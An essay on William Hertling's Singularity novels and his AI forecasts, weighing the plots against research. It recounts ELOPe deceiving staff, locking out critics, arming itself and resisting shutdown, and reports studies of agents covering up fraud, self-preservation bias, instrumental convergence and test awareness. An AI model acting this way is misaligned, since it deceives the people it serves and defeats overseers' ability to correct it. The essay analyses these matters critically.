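# William Hertling's Singularity novels and his public views on AI risk

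## William Hertling, his four novels and his case for fiction

William Hertling is an American programmer and science-fiction writer who lives in Portland, Oregon. Between 2011 and 2015 he published the four novels of the Singularity series. In them, artificial intelligence arises by accident, first from office software and later from a computer virus, and people spend the following three decades trying to live with it. During the same years he argued on his blog, on panels and in interviews that machines with human-level intelligence might be near and that too few people were thinking about what would follow.

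He came to fiction from the software industry. In the mid-1990s he was a graduate student in computer science at the University of Arizona, where, as he recalls in a guest essay for the venture capitalist Brad Feld, he studied how to send video over networks too slow to carry it. He co-founded the security company Tripwire and later worked at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) as a programmer and web strategist. He also entered the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered a million dollars for a film-recommendation algorithm 10% better than Netflix's own. Within a few weeks, Hertling writes, he saw that recommendation software could do many other jobs, and the email program in his first novel is an imagined example. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* and *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, both published in 2005, also pushed him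 towards the subject. He discussed both books' influence in an interview with the podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2014), *William Hertling*.

Three terms recur in Hertling's writing on AI. The first is strong AI, the kind he worries about. In an early 2012 blog post, he defined it as general-purpose intelligence that is "self-motivated, independently acting" and roughly equal to a human's in cognitive capacity. He saw little danger in anything less capable, pointing out that dogs are intelligent too but have never risen up against people. Because the definition requires motives as well as ability, it excludes a system that matches people at every task but acts only on request.

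The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes hard to foresee. The book blogger Warwick traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, and calls Vernor Vinge the most notable science-fiction writer to take it up. Take-off is the passage from human-level to far greater machine intelligence. Kurzweil describes a hard, or very fast, take-off. The programmer John Walker summarises it in Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*: computers that surpass the brain begin to design their own successors, and their abilities then approach the physical limits of computation in what would seem to people like almost no time. In a soft take-off, the change is gradual and people have time to react.

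### The four novels

*Avogadro Corp* (2011) is set almost entirely in Portland, at an Internet company that closely resembles Google. David Ryan and his chief architect, Mike Williams, are developing ELOPe, a program that rewrites emails to make them more persuasive. When an executive threatens to take away the program's servers, David secretly instructs it to maximise the project's success, which creates what Hertling calls in the book a "runaway artificial intelligence".

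*A.I. Apocalypse* (2012) picks up the story about ten years later. Leon Tsarev is a high-school student whose uncle works for the Russian mob and forces him to write a computer virus. The virus infects the world's computers and evolves into a society of AIs, the Phage. ELOPe is still running and is working with its creator to stop any other AI from appearing.

*The Last Firewall* (2013) is set in 2035, when robots and brain implants are common. Mike and Leon run an institute that licenses AIs and uses a reputation system to keep both AIs and people from doing harm. An AI named Adam gets around the restrictions, and the person best placed to stop it is Catherine Matthews, a nineteen-year-old who can manipulate the network through her implant.

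*The Turing Exception* (2015) opens with most of the cast on an island off Canada's west coast: Mike, Leon, Catherine (now Leon's wife), and their daughter Ada. ELOPe also returns. After runaway nanotechnology leads to the destruction of Miami, governments tighten their limits on AI, and an underground AI collective called XOR concludes that AI and humanity cannot coexist. Hertling, in *Books*, sets the story in 2043. Walker, in his Fourmilab review, counts ten years from the previous novel and arrives at 2045, while Feld says only "mid-2040s". The author's own date seems preferable.

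### Reception

Hertling published all four books himself. He spent eight months revising *The Last Firewall* for a literary agent before giving up on traditional publishers. He later published a second edition of *Avogadro Corp*, partly, he admits, because readers on Amazon kept complaining about its typos. *Avogadro Corp* was *Foreword Reviews*' science-fiction book of the year for 2011, and *A.I. Apocalypse* was nominated for the Prometheus Award for best novel. Hertling's *My Books* also lists a bronze medal for *The Last Firewall* from the Independent Publisher Book Awards in 2014.

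Much of the praise for the series comes from people close to it. Feld, the clearest case, recommended the novels to entrepreneurs as required reading and wrote that the issues in *Avogadro Corp* would affect people "by 2015, if not sooner". He also read the third and fourth books before publication, appears as a minor character in *The Last Firewall*, ran Hertling's guest essay on his own blog, and supplied quotations for Hertling's book pages. Gene Kim, who endorsed several of the books, is a friend from graduate school. Early reader ratings also need some discounting, because in December 2011 Hertling offered a Kindle Fire tablet and gift cards to people who helped promote *Avogadro Corp*, and writing a review was one way to take part.

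Reviewers with no visible tie to the author liked the books, with reservations. Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, called *Avogadro Corp* an excellent novel that gets its security details right, but did not recommend it for the Hall of Fame of the Cybersecurity Canon, Palo Alto Networks' list of recommended security books. Brian Barnett, a research assistant at a Washington-area policy institute, reviewed all four novels in the Potomac Institute's *Book Review*. He doubted that the future would unfold as Hertling portrays it, but valued the series for raising questions people might think can wait. Warwick, in *A cautionary tale about artificial intelligence*, gave the first book four out of five, and elsewhere called the third a disappointment. Walker was the most enthusiastic of the detailed reviewers, but he is harder to classify as independent because Hertling sent him an advance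 copy of *The Turing Exception*.

According to the speaker biography that the University of Colorado posted for its 2019 Conference on World Affairs, Hertling's books are required reading in a US Air Force course named Future Combat Strategy. Support for this claim is thin, because speakers usually supply their own biographies and no Air Force document has turned up to confirm it.

### What he said in his own name

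Hertling made most of his public statements on AI between 2012 and 2015. In March 2012 he sat on a panel about the future of AI at SXSW Interactive, a technology festival in Texas, with the researcher Chris Robson and the novelist Daniel H. Wilson. That year he also wrote an article on open-source robotics and AI for *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers. By 2013 he had explained his forecasting method in an essay, *How to Predict the Future*.

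Danaylov then featured Hertling regularly on the site Singularity Weblog. He published a first interview on 7 March 2014, an op-ed by Hertling three days later, a round table with the novelists Greg Bear and Ramez Naam in October, and a second interview in March 2015. Danaylov's page *William Hertling* (2015) collects all four. The second interview dealt more with danger than the first. It covered a kill switch for the Internet, Hertling's reading of James Barrat's book on AI risk, *Our Final Invention*, and whether AI or humanity itself is the greater threat to human survival. In 2014, Hertling also wrote a blog post about Elon Musk and AI.

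In his next two thrillers, *Kill Process* (2016) and *Kill Switch* (2018), he turned to privacy and social networks. By the time he spoke in Colorado in 2019, his biography gave these books as much space as the AI novels. A search found no statements by him about AI since 2022, so his views on ChatGPT and its successors are unknown, and every view attributed to him here predates them.

### The case for fiction, and the case against

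Hertling's March 2014 op-ed, *The Value of Science Fiction in Understanding the Singularity*, defends the genre he writes in. He had met people in machine intelligence who scoffed at the idea of reading science fiction, and he gave five reasons why they should read it.

Hertling first argued that people learn from stories without feeling lectured and without the defences they raise against unwelcome information. His model was *The Goal*, a novel about factory management that has sold more than two million copies and is widely taught in business schools. He also argued that science fiction widens what readers regard as possible. Readers used to the genre accept a spaceship at once and ask how a society aboard it would work, and Hertling thought new technology calls for the same habit. He added that a novelist can choose a setting and characters that make a difficult idea easier to grasp, and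 suggested that readers might learn more about the Bitcoin protocol from Stross's *Neptune's Brood* than from any non-fiction.

Hertling answered the complaint that novelists get the science wrong by saying that experts are imprecise too. Danaylov's guests had given almost as many definitions of the singularity as there were guests. But he thought a listener who heard enough of them could tell the common ground from the outliers, and that a reader of many novels could do the same. His last reason was that familiarity reduces hysteria. He wrote that audiences stay fairly calm about AI because they have seen friendly robots as well as murderous ones in stories, whereas genetically modified food frightens them because it has no such stories.

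Hertling's argument about possibility came from his own experience with readers. They often told him that *Avogadro Corp* stretched their sense of the plausible, and he was "somewhat shocked", because he had meant to keep the book as close to reality as he could. He came to think that the complaints came from people who were new to science fiction. That explanation is rather generous to himself, because readers who doubted ELOPe at the time were doubting something he had invented. In an earlier blog post he had gone through the technology in the first two novels item by item. The bunker data centre, the wave-power generators and the armed robots were real, and floating data centres were the subject of a Google patent application. But he marked ELOPe's ability to optimise language as "Made Up" and conceded that it was not a straightforward extrapolation from existing software.

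The standard objection to arguing from stories is that it is a fallacy to draw conclusions about the real world from things an author made up for a story. This objection is older than the novels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He developed it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, now on the site Read the Sequences.

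Yudkowsky complains partly of bias, because storytellers need conflict and survivors. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humankind simply dies out without warning, however likely that may be. His deeper point is that a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill it with detail, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest. He explains this using bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. A scenario as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* might be a 100-bit proposition, one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence only four candidates would remain, and a few more bits would almost settle the matter. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find a scenario worth asking about, and someone who starts from a film skips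 that step.

Yudkowsky's argument weakens some of Hertling's reasons more than others. If stories persuade by getting past people's defences, they do so equally well when they are wrong. Reading widely corrects errors only if authors make different ones, and the need for a good plot pushes them all towards the same ones. Calm that comes from familiarity with fictional robots is no better founded than panic, since neither depends on what real systems do. The argument does less damage to Hertling's claim that fiction widens the range of ideas people will consider, though Yudkowsky would answer that borrowed visions also crowd out readers' own, which he considers the worst harm they do.

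Discussing one of Vinge's characters, he does allow that an author's choice can be evidence of what the author believes. How much that evidence matters depends on how much weight the belief deserves. By that standard, *Avogadro Corp* is evidence that an experienced programmer found accidental AI credible in 2011. It is weak evidence about AI itself, and the detail that makes the book convincing also makes its exact plot less likely to come true. If a plot has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%.

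A novel can still lay out a mechanism step by step, so that people who know the field can test each step. Readers have done this with *Avogadro Corp*, with mixed results. ELOPe gets its way by deceiving employees, and Howitt recognised all its tricks as forms of social engineering that most security professionals have seen in their careers. Google employees found the novel's office less convincing. ELOPe's power comes from people making decisions by email, as remote colleagues did at the company where Hertling had spent years, but the employees told him that people at Google make far more decisions face to face.

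## How AI arises by accident in Avogadro Corp and A.I. Apocalypse

*Avogadro Corp* grew out of a lunchtime argument. Hertling argued that faster computers made human-level AI inevitable. A friend replied that people would still have to write the program and were not clever enough to write a mind equal to their own, then challenged him to describe how such a machine could come about. In *the lost kickstarter campaign*, Hertling (2014) recalls answering with a scenario extrapolated from known programming techniques, which became the novel's plot.

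The scenario avoids the friend's objection because nobody in it tries to program a mind. This is accidental emergence, in which strong AI appears in a system that nobody built for that purpose. Hertling's definition of strong AI requires motives as well as ability, so a story of accidental emergence has to explain how the AI gets both.

The two novels explain their AIs' motives differently. A programmer gives ELOPe a goal, and it becomes dangerous by pursuing that goal too well. The Phage, which nobody gave a goal, descends from a virus that copies itself with variations, and the variants that spread and defend themselves best displace the rest. Mal Warwick on Books' *artificial general intelligence* treats both stories as cases of general AI evolving from an attempt to do something else, but the evidence for and against each is different.

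### ELOPe, step by step

ELOPe starts as a feature that suggests more persuasive wording to users of the company's email service. John Walker's review in Fourmilab's *Books by Hertling, William* describes the method as statistical analysis of text. Because the service handles everyone's mail, the program can also draw on the recipient's earlier emails with other people. In a pilot test, the suggestions work even on members of the ELOPe team who know the program has altered the text.

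The feature needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, a defect David Ryan conceals from the company's executives. The executive's ultimatum gives the team two weeks to reduce the load. A few days before the deadline, the team still has no solution, and David stays up late to add his secret instruction, which makes ELOPe scan the company's internal mail and covertly rewrite any message that mentions the project.

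At first the change does what David wanted. The project receives 5,000 servers from other divisions, and specialists in high-performance computing arrive to improve the code. ELOPe then uses email to commission software that connects it to other applications, according to Wayland's (2012) review in the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter. People who look too closely at the project lose access to their accounts or leave on pointless errands. Mike Williams ends up in Wisconsin when David needs him. ELOPe also arranges weapons for the company's offshore data centre, and David tries to remove his code but no longer can.

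Gene Keyes, an auditor who distrusts computers, uncovers the financial side of the scheme because he works from paper, which ELOPe cannot edit. Keyes, David and Mike try to shut the program down, but it anticipates each attempt. Mike also notices from the news that ELOPe seems to be fostering peace agreements and steadying financial markets, so the characters question whether to stop it at all.

David does not intend to create an AI, and Hertling's book page calls it an "accidental creation," but it results from his deliberate deception. He has already misled his superiors about the servers when he tampers with his colleagues' mail. The tampering gives the software both a goal and the means to pursue it. It also removes a safeguard, because under the original design a person saw each suggestion and decided whether to use it. The story assumes that one engineer can alter the company's whole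 mail system overnight without anyone reviewing the change.

### The argument behind the plot

The plot depends on two premises. The first is that a program needs a model of people to persuade them, so a program that persuades well enough must come to understand human thought. The second is that a system with a goal and a way to act will acquire instrumental goals, meaning goals it pursues because they help it reach the original one.

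Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested something close to the premise about persuasion with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target lacks four of nine relevant facts. Learning all four would lead it to a proposal the persuader does not want, so the persuader must reveal two particular facts and withhold the others. Persuaders could see what the target knew and valued in one version of the game, but had to ask or infer this in the other.

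OpenAI's model o3 tried to persuade a software bot that responded only to relevant facts. It excelled when shown the bot's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when it had to discover them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. With human targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so when the target's knowledge and values were shown. Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can persuade people without any explicit reasoning about their minds.

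This weakens the premise. ELOPe could edit emails very well without understanding anyone, so its success in the pilot test would not show that a mind was forming. The later plot requires much more, because getting Mike out of the way at the right moment takes a plan based on what several people know and will do. ELOPe's archive of old mail does give it one advantage that o3 lacked in the harder version of the game, since it contains much of what a persuader would otherwise have to ask. o3 also dates from 2025, so its failure in that version is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

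*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, writing in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2012, as the most prominent advocates of the premise about instrumental goals. This premise, called instrumental convergence, is that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. For example, an agent can't work toward its goal if it no longer exists, and it can usually do more with more resources.

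Suppose, as an invented example, that ELOPe scores each possible version of an email by the chance that the project will survive. Leaving the text alone scores 30%, a version that wins more servers scores 60%, and one that also sends a suspicious auditor to the wrong city scores 65%. The program sends the third version because it scores highest. It can make this choice just by comparing scores, without fearing being switched off or wanting power.

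But to score the third email correctly, the program must predict how several people will behave over days or weeks. A program that estimated only whether a recipient would agree to a request would never find the advantage of removing the auditor. David's change gives ELOPe a far more ambitious goal, but a night of programming doesn't give it the knowledge to foresee such distant effects. Hertling partly addresses this gap by having ELOPe get programmers to improve its code and contractors to arm its barges, though ELOPe still has to work out what to ask them for.

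An intermediate goal can also be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) separates the two, describing the usefulness of goals such as self-preservation as support for the further thesis that rational agents will act on them by default. An agent might fail to notice the opportunity, or its training might have given it other aims that rule the action out. ELOPe has no other aims. David told it to maximise the project's success and, as far as the plot summaries show, set no limits on how it could do so.

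The definition of instrumental convergence in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) covers only intermediate goals that nobody explicitly requested. ELOPe's winning of servers hardly qualifies, since David made his change for that purpose. Locking out colleagues and acquiring weapons do qualify, and these later actions turn dishonest office software into a danger.

### Smart Reply and the agents that followed

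Four years after the novel, Google released Smart Reply, a real program that wrote email. It read an incoming message and offered three short answers, which the user could send, edit or ignore. Hertling (2015), in *google announces elope*, wrote that it was "not exactly ELOPe" but getting closer. When Google introduced Smart Compose, which suggests text as the user types, Hertling (2018), in *tech developments*, jokingly called it "Google's ELOPe".

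ELOPe's resemblance to Smart Reply is mostly superficial. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach et al., 2016) describes a neural network trained to maximize the probability of the replies people had actually written. The training data consisted of 238 million messages, 153 million of which had received no response. For each incoming message, the system looks for the most probable reply. ELOPe would need to find the wording most likely to get the sender what they want. To learn that, it would need a record of what happened after people sent their emails, whereas Smart Reply learned only from pairs of messages and replies.

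A fault in an early prototype shows how different the two aims are. Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) recounts that the prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in response to almost anything. The phrase is very common in email, so it was a statistically safe guess when the network was unsure, but it would be disastrous in most business correspondence. The engineers corrected the fault by marking down replies that were common everywhere, which favoured those that suited the particular message.

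Engineers adjusted Smart Reply to get more users to tap its suggestions. They found that click-through fell by about 7.5% when they stopped forcing the three options to differ in meaning. They also restricted the system to a prepared set of responses, with human raters checking how the software had grouped them, and a separate network limited suggestions to about 11% of messages. The feature came to assist with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox, Google's alternative app for Gmail, but it could not act by itself because a person had to send every message.

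Developers now build agents from large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and let them use software directly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents their own email accounts and unrestricted command-line access. The agents answered routine mail without asking, referred odd or suspicious messages to their human owners, and could edit their own operating instructions. The researchers granted this freedom openly as part of the experiment, while David had to give ELOPe comparable freedom in secret.

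*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that AI agents covered up fraud and violent crime after being told to monitor employees' messages and keep a fictional firm profitable. The setting is close to the novel's, but the mechanism is less so. The firm's chief executive asks the agent to delete the evidence, so an agent that complies may just be obeying, whereas nobody asks ELOPe to get rid of its critics. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which can change how they behave.

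Experiments on self-preservation face a related difficulty. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that apparent self-preservation may come from conflicting instructions. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown has to disobey one instruction, and choosing the task does not necessarily mean that it wants to survive. ELOPe's instructions contain no such conflict, so its motives are easier to infer than a real model's.

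### The Phage, step by step

In *A.I. Apocalypse*, the accident again begins with a crime, though this time the programmer acts under threat. Leon writes a virus to restore his uncle's botnet, a network of hijacked computers that has shrunk to about 5,000 machines. He knows little about computer viruses but a lot about biology, so he designs a program that changes as it copies itself and takes useful code from the computers it infects, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another.

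Leon's uncle releases the virus, and Leon goes to sleep. According to Fourmilab, it has taken over most of the world's networked devices by the time he wakes. Wayland says the spread takes "days". Telephones, door locks, vehicles and payment systems stop working because their processors are running only the virus. New York begins to burn while its fire engines stand idle, and the loss of transport and food supplies puts billions of lives at risk. Only ELOPe's private network and some well-protected military systems resist the virus.

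The virus keeps evolving after it has filled the network. Separate copies start to work together and achieve more than they could alone, which Walker compares to the appearance of multicellular life. The resulting AIs communicate, form tribes, barter with one another and later trade with people. Feld credits them with "a society, and a will to live". Because they evolved differently, they disagree about humans. Some see the benefit of cooperation, but the most aggressive declare war on ELOPe and humanity, and a worldwide battle takes place within minutes.

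ELOPe protects itself because the project cannot succeed without it, so its survival is an instrumental goal. The Phage's will to live evolved, and its ancestors did not need to reason about survival. Variants that happened to defend themselves left more copies, and after enough generations almost every surviving program did so. Changing ELOPe's instructions so that it no longer cared about the project might in principle pacify it, but the Phage has no comparable instruction to change.

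### How fast could programs evolve?

Of the two kinds of speed in the story, the speed of infection is easier to believe. Going from 5,000 machines to about 5 billion takes only 20 doublings. If the number of infected machines doubled every 20 minutes, the virus would get there in under seven hours. The variety of targets makes this less plausible, since a flaw in one type of phone is unlikely to give the virus access to a door lock or a car. Leon's virus has to evolve a way into each of them during the same night.

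The evolution of intelligence cannot be calculated in this way. It requires a long series of improvements, many of which depend on earlier ones, and each must help the virus spread for selection to preserve it. Experiments support some of the early stages. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which self-copying programs competed for processor time and parasites appeared. In another simulated world, evolved agents developed predation and cooperation.

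Their own experiment is a closer test of open-ended evolution. It uses Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory, typically 8,000 cells, and try to crash each other. Warriors can copy themselves and overwrite their opponents' code. The researchers started with one warrior and evolved a second to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on. At each step, a language model proposed changes to the code, and the software kept the best warrior for each style of play.

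Competition produced more capable programs. A warrior evolved against a single opponent could defeat or draw with only 27.9% of human-written warriors on average, but later rounds produced more general warriors. One warrior that the researchers highlight defeated about 80% of the human-written ones. Across 96 independent runs, the warriors grew more alike in behaviour, though their code remained as varied as before. Within each run, their behaviour changed more and more slowly.

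The Phage does the opposite, branching into rival societies and evolving faster over time. The experiment does not rule this out. Kumar and colleagues note that some of the slowdown was to be expected, because each new opponent matters less as the list of old ones grows. The convergence was also weak and visible only across many runs. Their warriors ran in a tiny memory and evolved in a single line, whereas the Phage has billions of machines, many populations changing at once, and the world's software to absorb. Still, "general" in Core War means able to beat many kinds of opponent at one game, and nothing in the results suggests that such programs would develop language or trade.

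Random change is another obstacle. In a language like the one Core War uses, most mutations produce programs that do not work, so nearly all attempts in a blind search fail. Hertling's design partly addresses this by borrowing code from infected computers, since that code has at least worked somewhere before. But it must also work inside the virus, and a routine that runs a lift or a payment terminal will seldom improve a virus.

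### Accident and deliberate training

Wayland takes both novels to mean that intelligence will appear once enough computers are connected, and Hertling argued something close to this over lunch. But ELOPe also needs David's directive, and the Phage needs Leon's design. Real AI systems have needed far more deliberate work than either, and companies spend heavily on training today's leading models to make them more capable.

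ELOPe's development partly resembles current practice. Large language models, like Smart Reply, start by learning to predict text, but their abilities extend well beyond that task, and people then give them goals and access to email. The order is different in the novel, where ELOPe is a specialised tool that becomes generally intelligent while pursuing a goal it was given. Developers today build a broadly capable model first, and users give it goals afterwards. An agent using such a model could still take harmful steps that nobody requested, as in the novel, but this would not require the jump from editing email to general intelligence, which is the novel's least supported step.

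Engineers also use selection in real AI research. They decide what counts as success, generate many candidate programs and keep those that score best, which has improved chip designs and methods for multiplying matrices. Nobody sets such a score for the Phage, which is selected only for survival. The Phage also has to reach intelligence by varying itself and scavenging code, while Kumar and colleagues generated mutations with GPT-4.1 mini, a model that OpenAI had already trained.

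## His forecast of human-level AI from hardware trends

The novels imagine how strong AI might appear. Hertling estimated when it might appear using a spreadsheet he had kept since the mid-1990s, which listed the processing power, memory, disk size and modem speed of the computers he had owned. His essay *How to Predict the Future* explains his method of dating an invention by projecting when the computing hardware it needs will be available. Hertling thought following hardware was "always simpler and more accurate" than following software.

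He came to this view as a graduate student. Dozens of researchers were improving video compression and network protocols, and he kept hearing that next year would be the year for video. After several such years he stopped forecasting compression and asked only when connections would be fast enough to carry video without a breakthrough.

### The three steps

Hertling first calculated a growth rate from the speeds of two Intel processors. The Pentium Pro of 1996 ran at 541 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and the Core i7-3960X of 2011 ran at 177,730 MIPS, about 328.5 times as fast. The fifteenth root of 328.5 is 1.47, so speed grew about 47% a year over those 15 years and doubled about every 1.8 years.

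He projected the trend forward by multiplying 177,730 MIPS by 1.47 for every year after 2011. With the unrounded rate, this gives 5.75 million MIPS in 2020, 39.7 million in 2025 and 13 billion in 2040. Hertling calls such trends linear, by which he means smooth, though growth by a constant factor is exponential.

The last step is to estimate what hardware an invention needs and find the year when the trend reaches that level. For streaming video, Hertling assumed a picture of 320 by 200 pixels, or 64,000 pixels. At one byte per pixel and 16 frames a second, the signal needs about 8.2 megabits a second. He expected software to compress it to a fifth of that, about 1.6 megabits a second. His spreadsheet showed home connections reaching that speed in 2005, and YouTube arrived in February of that year.

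The date is not very sensitive to the assumed compression. Hertling's projections imply that connection speeds grew about 1.5-fold a year between 2005 and 2012. If he had assumed twentyfold compression, video would have needed a quarter of the bandwidth, and the date would have moved to 2001 or 2002. Much of the method's appeal is that exponential growth turns a large error in the requirement into a modest error in the date.

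Hertling also recommended checking a trend by projecting two older data points to the present and comparing the result with reality. Projecting from his modems of 1986 and 1998 gave a 25-megabit connection in 2012, when he actually had 30. The method also works reasonably well for processors. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2003 ran at 9,726 MIPS, and the trend from 1996 to 2003 gives about 264,000 for 2011, about 50% more than the Core i7 delivered. The projection was less accurate for the physical size of computers. It predicted a phone of about one cubic inch, but Hertling reported that his own was six.

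### From faster chips to human-level AI

To apply the method to human-level AI, Hertling needed to know how much computing a brain does. Estimates vary enormously, and many computers can share the work, so he gave a range of dates from 2024 to 2050. For the earliest date, he assumed a cluster of more than 1,000 computers.

At his growth rate, computers become about 23,000 times faster between 2024 and 2050, so the range allows for an error of that size in the estimate of the computing power required. A tenfold error moves the date by only six years. A program that needed 1,000 computers in 2024 would run on one by about 2042.

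Hertling's friend had objected at lunch that somebody would still have to write the program. Hertling argued that an invention becomes possible once the hardware is good enough, and inevitable once that hardware is widespread, because thousands of people can then attempt it. In his view, someone was bound to invent online music sharing once enough people had the bandwidth, and Napster happened to be first.

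His example for AI was Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It had 2,880 processor cores and about $3 million worth of hardware. Hertling expected personal computers to match it by about 2025. He wrote that hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts would then work on an open-source equivalent, and "AI will really take off". As evidence of interest, he pointed out that more than 100,000 people had registered for Stanford University's free AI course.

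Hertling's argument is weak where it moves from human-level AI being possible to it being inevitable. He admitted that the method does not suit every invention, and doubted that anyone could have predicted Wikipedia, even with hindsight. Watson shows how little a hardware comparison can reveal. In Computerwoche's *Brain behind IBM's Watson not unlike a human's*, IBM's Tony Pearson compares Watson's 80 teraflops (trillion arithmetic operations a second) with Kurzweil's estimate of about 100 for a human brain, and calls the machine "80% human". But Watson answered quiz questions, and a quarter more hardware would have matched Kurzweil's estimate without making it a person's equal.

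### Objections and his replies

The main objection came from a roboticist on Hertling's SXSW panel in March 2012. In an *IEEE Spectrum* article the following month, *The Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Is Open*, Hertling recalled that the roboticist expected AI to advance as it always had, through hard-won improvements in narrow fields by highly intelligent people working on obscure mathematics. Hertling did not name him, but the Los Angeles Times' *Be afraid* (2012) attributes a similar argument to Daniel Wilson. Wilson argued that Watson had come from many separate research efforts, and that this kind of progress would give people time to deal with surprises.

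Hertling agreed that the problems were hard but thought crowds could solve them. He wrote that the staff of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have expected their business to stay the same, until Wikipedia's volunteers outdid their small pool of experts. He also pointed to hobbyists building drone autopilots for $500, when laboratory versions had once cost $20,000.

Wilson's point was about problems that nobody had solved, and neither example quite answers it. Wikipedia's volunteers compile existing knowledge, and the hobbyists were making a cheaper version of something laboratories had already built. Watson's history also favours Wilson's argument, since IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* records that a team of more than two dozen people took five years to perfect the system.

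At the same panel, Hertling told the audience that cats have about 10% of a human's brainpower, so a robotic cat wandering down the street would mean that human-level AI was about ten years away. A listener who commented on Hertling (2012), *Podcast from The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the gap as seven years, and Hertling's own growth rate gives six. All three figures depend on machines acquiring abilities in order of brain size, but language models learned to write essays and software without first learning to move around like a cat.

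Another objection was that chips would run into physical limits. Hertling remembered reading the same warning about Intel's 80386 processor in the mid-1980s. When growth in clock speeds later slowed, manufacturers put more cores on each chip. He expected graphene or quantum processors to continue the trend if silicon could not. He accepted that some limits are real, such as the amount of land left to settle, but thought that people often mistake a manufacturing problem for a physical limit.

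Critics also told Hertling that programmers might find a more efficient way to produce intelligence than the brain's, in which case his hardware estimates would be too high. He replied that he would "bet on millions of years of evolution". His later *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) contains a counterexample. It notes that chess software on ordinary commercial hardware has been able to beat the strongest human players since 2005. A fast desktop processor of 2005 ran at about 12,000 MIPS, roughly one two-millionth of the speed of the 1,000-computer cluster in his earliest forecast. Chess is only one skill, so this does not show that general intelligence needs equally little computing power, but it does show that evolution's method need not be the most efficient one for a particular task.

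The 2014 post replied to the novelist Ramez Naam, who had argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that very little work on strong AI was under way because there was a lack of incentives. Hertling answered that governments and companies were already spending billions, and that people would want AI companions and customer-service agents able to pursue goals flexibly. Naam also argued that nobody knew how to build such a mind. Hertling replied that aviation had spent nearly a century on gliders before engines made powered flight practical, and that progress in AI might similarly depend on an enabling technology.

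Hertling was less certain here than in the essay. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying quantities that nobody knows well. He conceded that the singularity might be a hundred years off "instead of twenty or thirty".

He agreed with Naam that a hard take-off was unlikely. Suppose the first strong AI fills 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself to test, each of which takes 12 hours to train and check. One round would last 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, because too few computers would be free to run many tests at once. As hardware improved, the same AI would need 100 computers after ten years and only one after twenty, so one AI would gradually become many. These figures assume that computing power doubles every 18 months. At the slower rate he measured in his essay, the AI would still need four or five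 computers after twenty years.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Date he gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Music-downloading service | 1999 or 2000 | Napster, June 1999 |
| Practical streaming video | 2005 | YouTube, February 2005 |
| Last magnetic hard disk | 2016 | Still in production in 2026 |
| Personal computer at 5.75 million MIPS | 2020 | About 2.36 million at best |
| Watson-level personal computer | About 2025 | Yes in ability, no in processor cores |
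| Computer small enough to implant in the skull | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Human-level AI | 2024 to 2050 | Range still open |

Hertling reported his successful predictions himself, after they had come true. His essay doesn't include the spreadsheet from the 1990s or a list of failed forecasts, so readers can't tell how many predictions he made in all. The closest thing to a witness is his friend Gene Kim, who Hertling says laughed at his streaming video prediction. The forecasts still open when he published the essay are a fairer test.

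The hard-disk forecast was plainly wrong. Chen (2026), in *What Seagate's blowout quarter signals about the next two years*, reports that the disk maker Seagate took in $3.6 billion in its latest quarter, by almost every measure its strongest in over a decade. Hsiao (2026), in *WD posts record fiscal fourth quarter*, describes similar growth at Western Digital and attributes it to AI data centre construction. Hertling had projected when flash drives would overtake magnetic ones in capacity, but a technology can do that without driving its rival off the market, because buyers also care about price. Udinmwen (2026), in *Toshiba is chasing a bigger slice of the AI storage boom*, reports that AI companies still choose the slower disks because they are cheaper.

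His processor forecast was too high by a factor of about 2.4, even compared with AMD's 64-core Threadripper 3990X, an expensive high-end desktop chip. AMD's 16-core Ryzen of 2019 reached about 750,000 MIPS, a fifth of what his formula gives for that year. Annual growth in processor speed had slowed from a factor of 1.47 to 1.33 for the most powerful desktop chips and about 1.2 for those below them.

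Some of the error comes from relying on two data points. If Hertling had ended his trend with the Core i7-2600K, a more ordinary chip from 2011, he would have forecast about 2.95 million MIPS for 2020. MIPS is also a poor measure because the result depends on which instructions a test uses.

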